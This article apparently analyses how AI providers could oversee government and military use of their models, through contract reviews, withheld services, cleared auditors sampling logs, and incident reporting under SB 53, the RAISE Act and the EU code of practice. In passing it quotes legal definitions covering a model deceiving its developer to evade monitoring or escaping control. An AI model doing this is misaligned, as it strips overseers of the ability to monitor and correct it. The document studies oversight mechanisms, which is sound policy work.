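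Microsoft said in June 2026 that it was changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them. It has not published the questions it will ask or said what would make it refuse a contract. A review would probably help most when the buyer is open about its plans, as an intelligence agency may be if it considers its work lawful.

Plans can also change after the contract begins. Ynet reports that Microsoft will periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy. In its own summary, Microsoft promises only to periodically review the policies themselves and how they apply when the work or political circumstances change, and to reconsider what should trigger additional checks, such as work in a conflict zone.

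Microsoft has sometimes used a stricter process, judging requests individually. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, on terms that went beyond its standard agreements. The company says it approved some requests and denied others. This process lets a provider ask about the purpose of each request before helping, but it is practical only for a small number of unusual requests, not for an application that sends thousands a day.

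### Withholding services and simplifying the rules

A provider can also refuse to sell a particular service. It might sell an intelligence agency storage but not transcription or translation, which would make a large collection of recordings harder to search. The agency could use open-weight models instead, so the refusal may only delay the work or make it more expensive.

Offering a model only through the cloud, as OpenAI does with the US military, lets the provider stop future use but not control what the customer does with answers it has already received.

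A provider could replace some rules about purpose with rules about who the customer is, such as the exclusion of intelligence agencies from OpenAI's military agreement. Such a rule is simpler, but it would also stop an agency from using a model to translate foreign newspapers. It wouldn't prevent mass surveillance by the police unless the provider barred them too.

### Letting an independent auditor read the logs

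An auditor could examine evidence that the customer won't show the provider. Suppose a military keeps the logs of its AI use on its own classified network. An auditor with a security clearance could compare a random sample of the requests with the orders and legal authorisations behind them. The auditor could then tell the provider whether the military followed the contract, without revealing details of its operations.

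The auditor could read a random sample of requests instead of all of them. If one request in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one in a million did, the chance would be about 0.3%. Random sampling is therefore better for finding routine violations than for finding a single forbidden operation. To recognise a violation, the auditor might also need records from other military systems.

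The customer might delete incriminating log entries before the audit. To check for this, the auditor could compare the number of requests in the log with a count kept by the company that runs the servers. The comparison would work only if that company kept its count independently, and it wouldn't reveal work the customer did with a different model.

Microsoft's use of Covington & Burling was far from this kind of audit, because Microsoft chose the lawyers and they did not read the ministry's content. An auditor chosen by both the provider and the customer would be more independent, though a government might still refuse to open its most secret programmes to audit.

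State laws provide little help. MultiState reports that New York dropped a requirement for third-party audits from the final RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it doesn't give those experts a right to inspect customers' logs.

### What can incident reports reveal?

A developer that can't observe use may still learn about its consequences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a November 2025 paper, argues that incident reporting can make it easier to see how people use AI models after release, and notes that nuclear power and civil aviation already have incident reporting systems.

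California and New York have written similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Both use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model parameters or a loss of control over the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.

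A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An operation like the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude would probably not qualify, because Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Mass surveillance would seldom qualify either. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

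The laws differ on when a developer must report:

| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

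Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that receives a credible newspaper report of an incident but avoids confirming it has less protection under New York's wording. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but does not let victims sue under the act.

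In both states, members of the public can also report incidents, so a contractor's engineer could tell the authorities about something the developer never saw. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Individual reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will mainly see anonymised summaries, which California must publish annually from 2027 and New York from 2028.

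The duty to report can fall on a company that doesn't have the evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only host or use other developers' models. If a covered Claude model on Amazon Bedrock contributed to a disaster, Anthropic would have to report it, even though AWS processed the prompts.

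The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must review police reports, news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases for evidence of incidents, even if they have no access to prompts. They must also help users and other companies report problems.

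The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The last group includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover some mass surveillance. But the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

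Suppose a newspaper reported that the contractor in the earlier example had used a hosted model with zero data retention (ZDR) to help a police force illegally monitor an entire European city. If the developer had signed the code and thought the report was probably right, it would have to send the EU's AI Office an initial account within 15 days, covering the dates, the victims and the model's role as far as it knew them. It would also have to note which required information it did not yet have. Regulators would then know what was missing and could ask the contractor or the police for it.

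This process depends on someone noticing the harm. A company usually finds out when ransomware locks its computers, but people whose phone calls an agency secretly records may never know there was anything to report.
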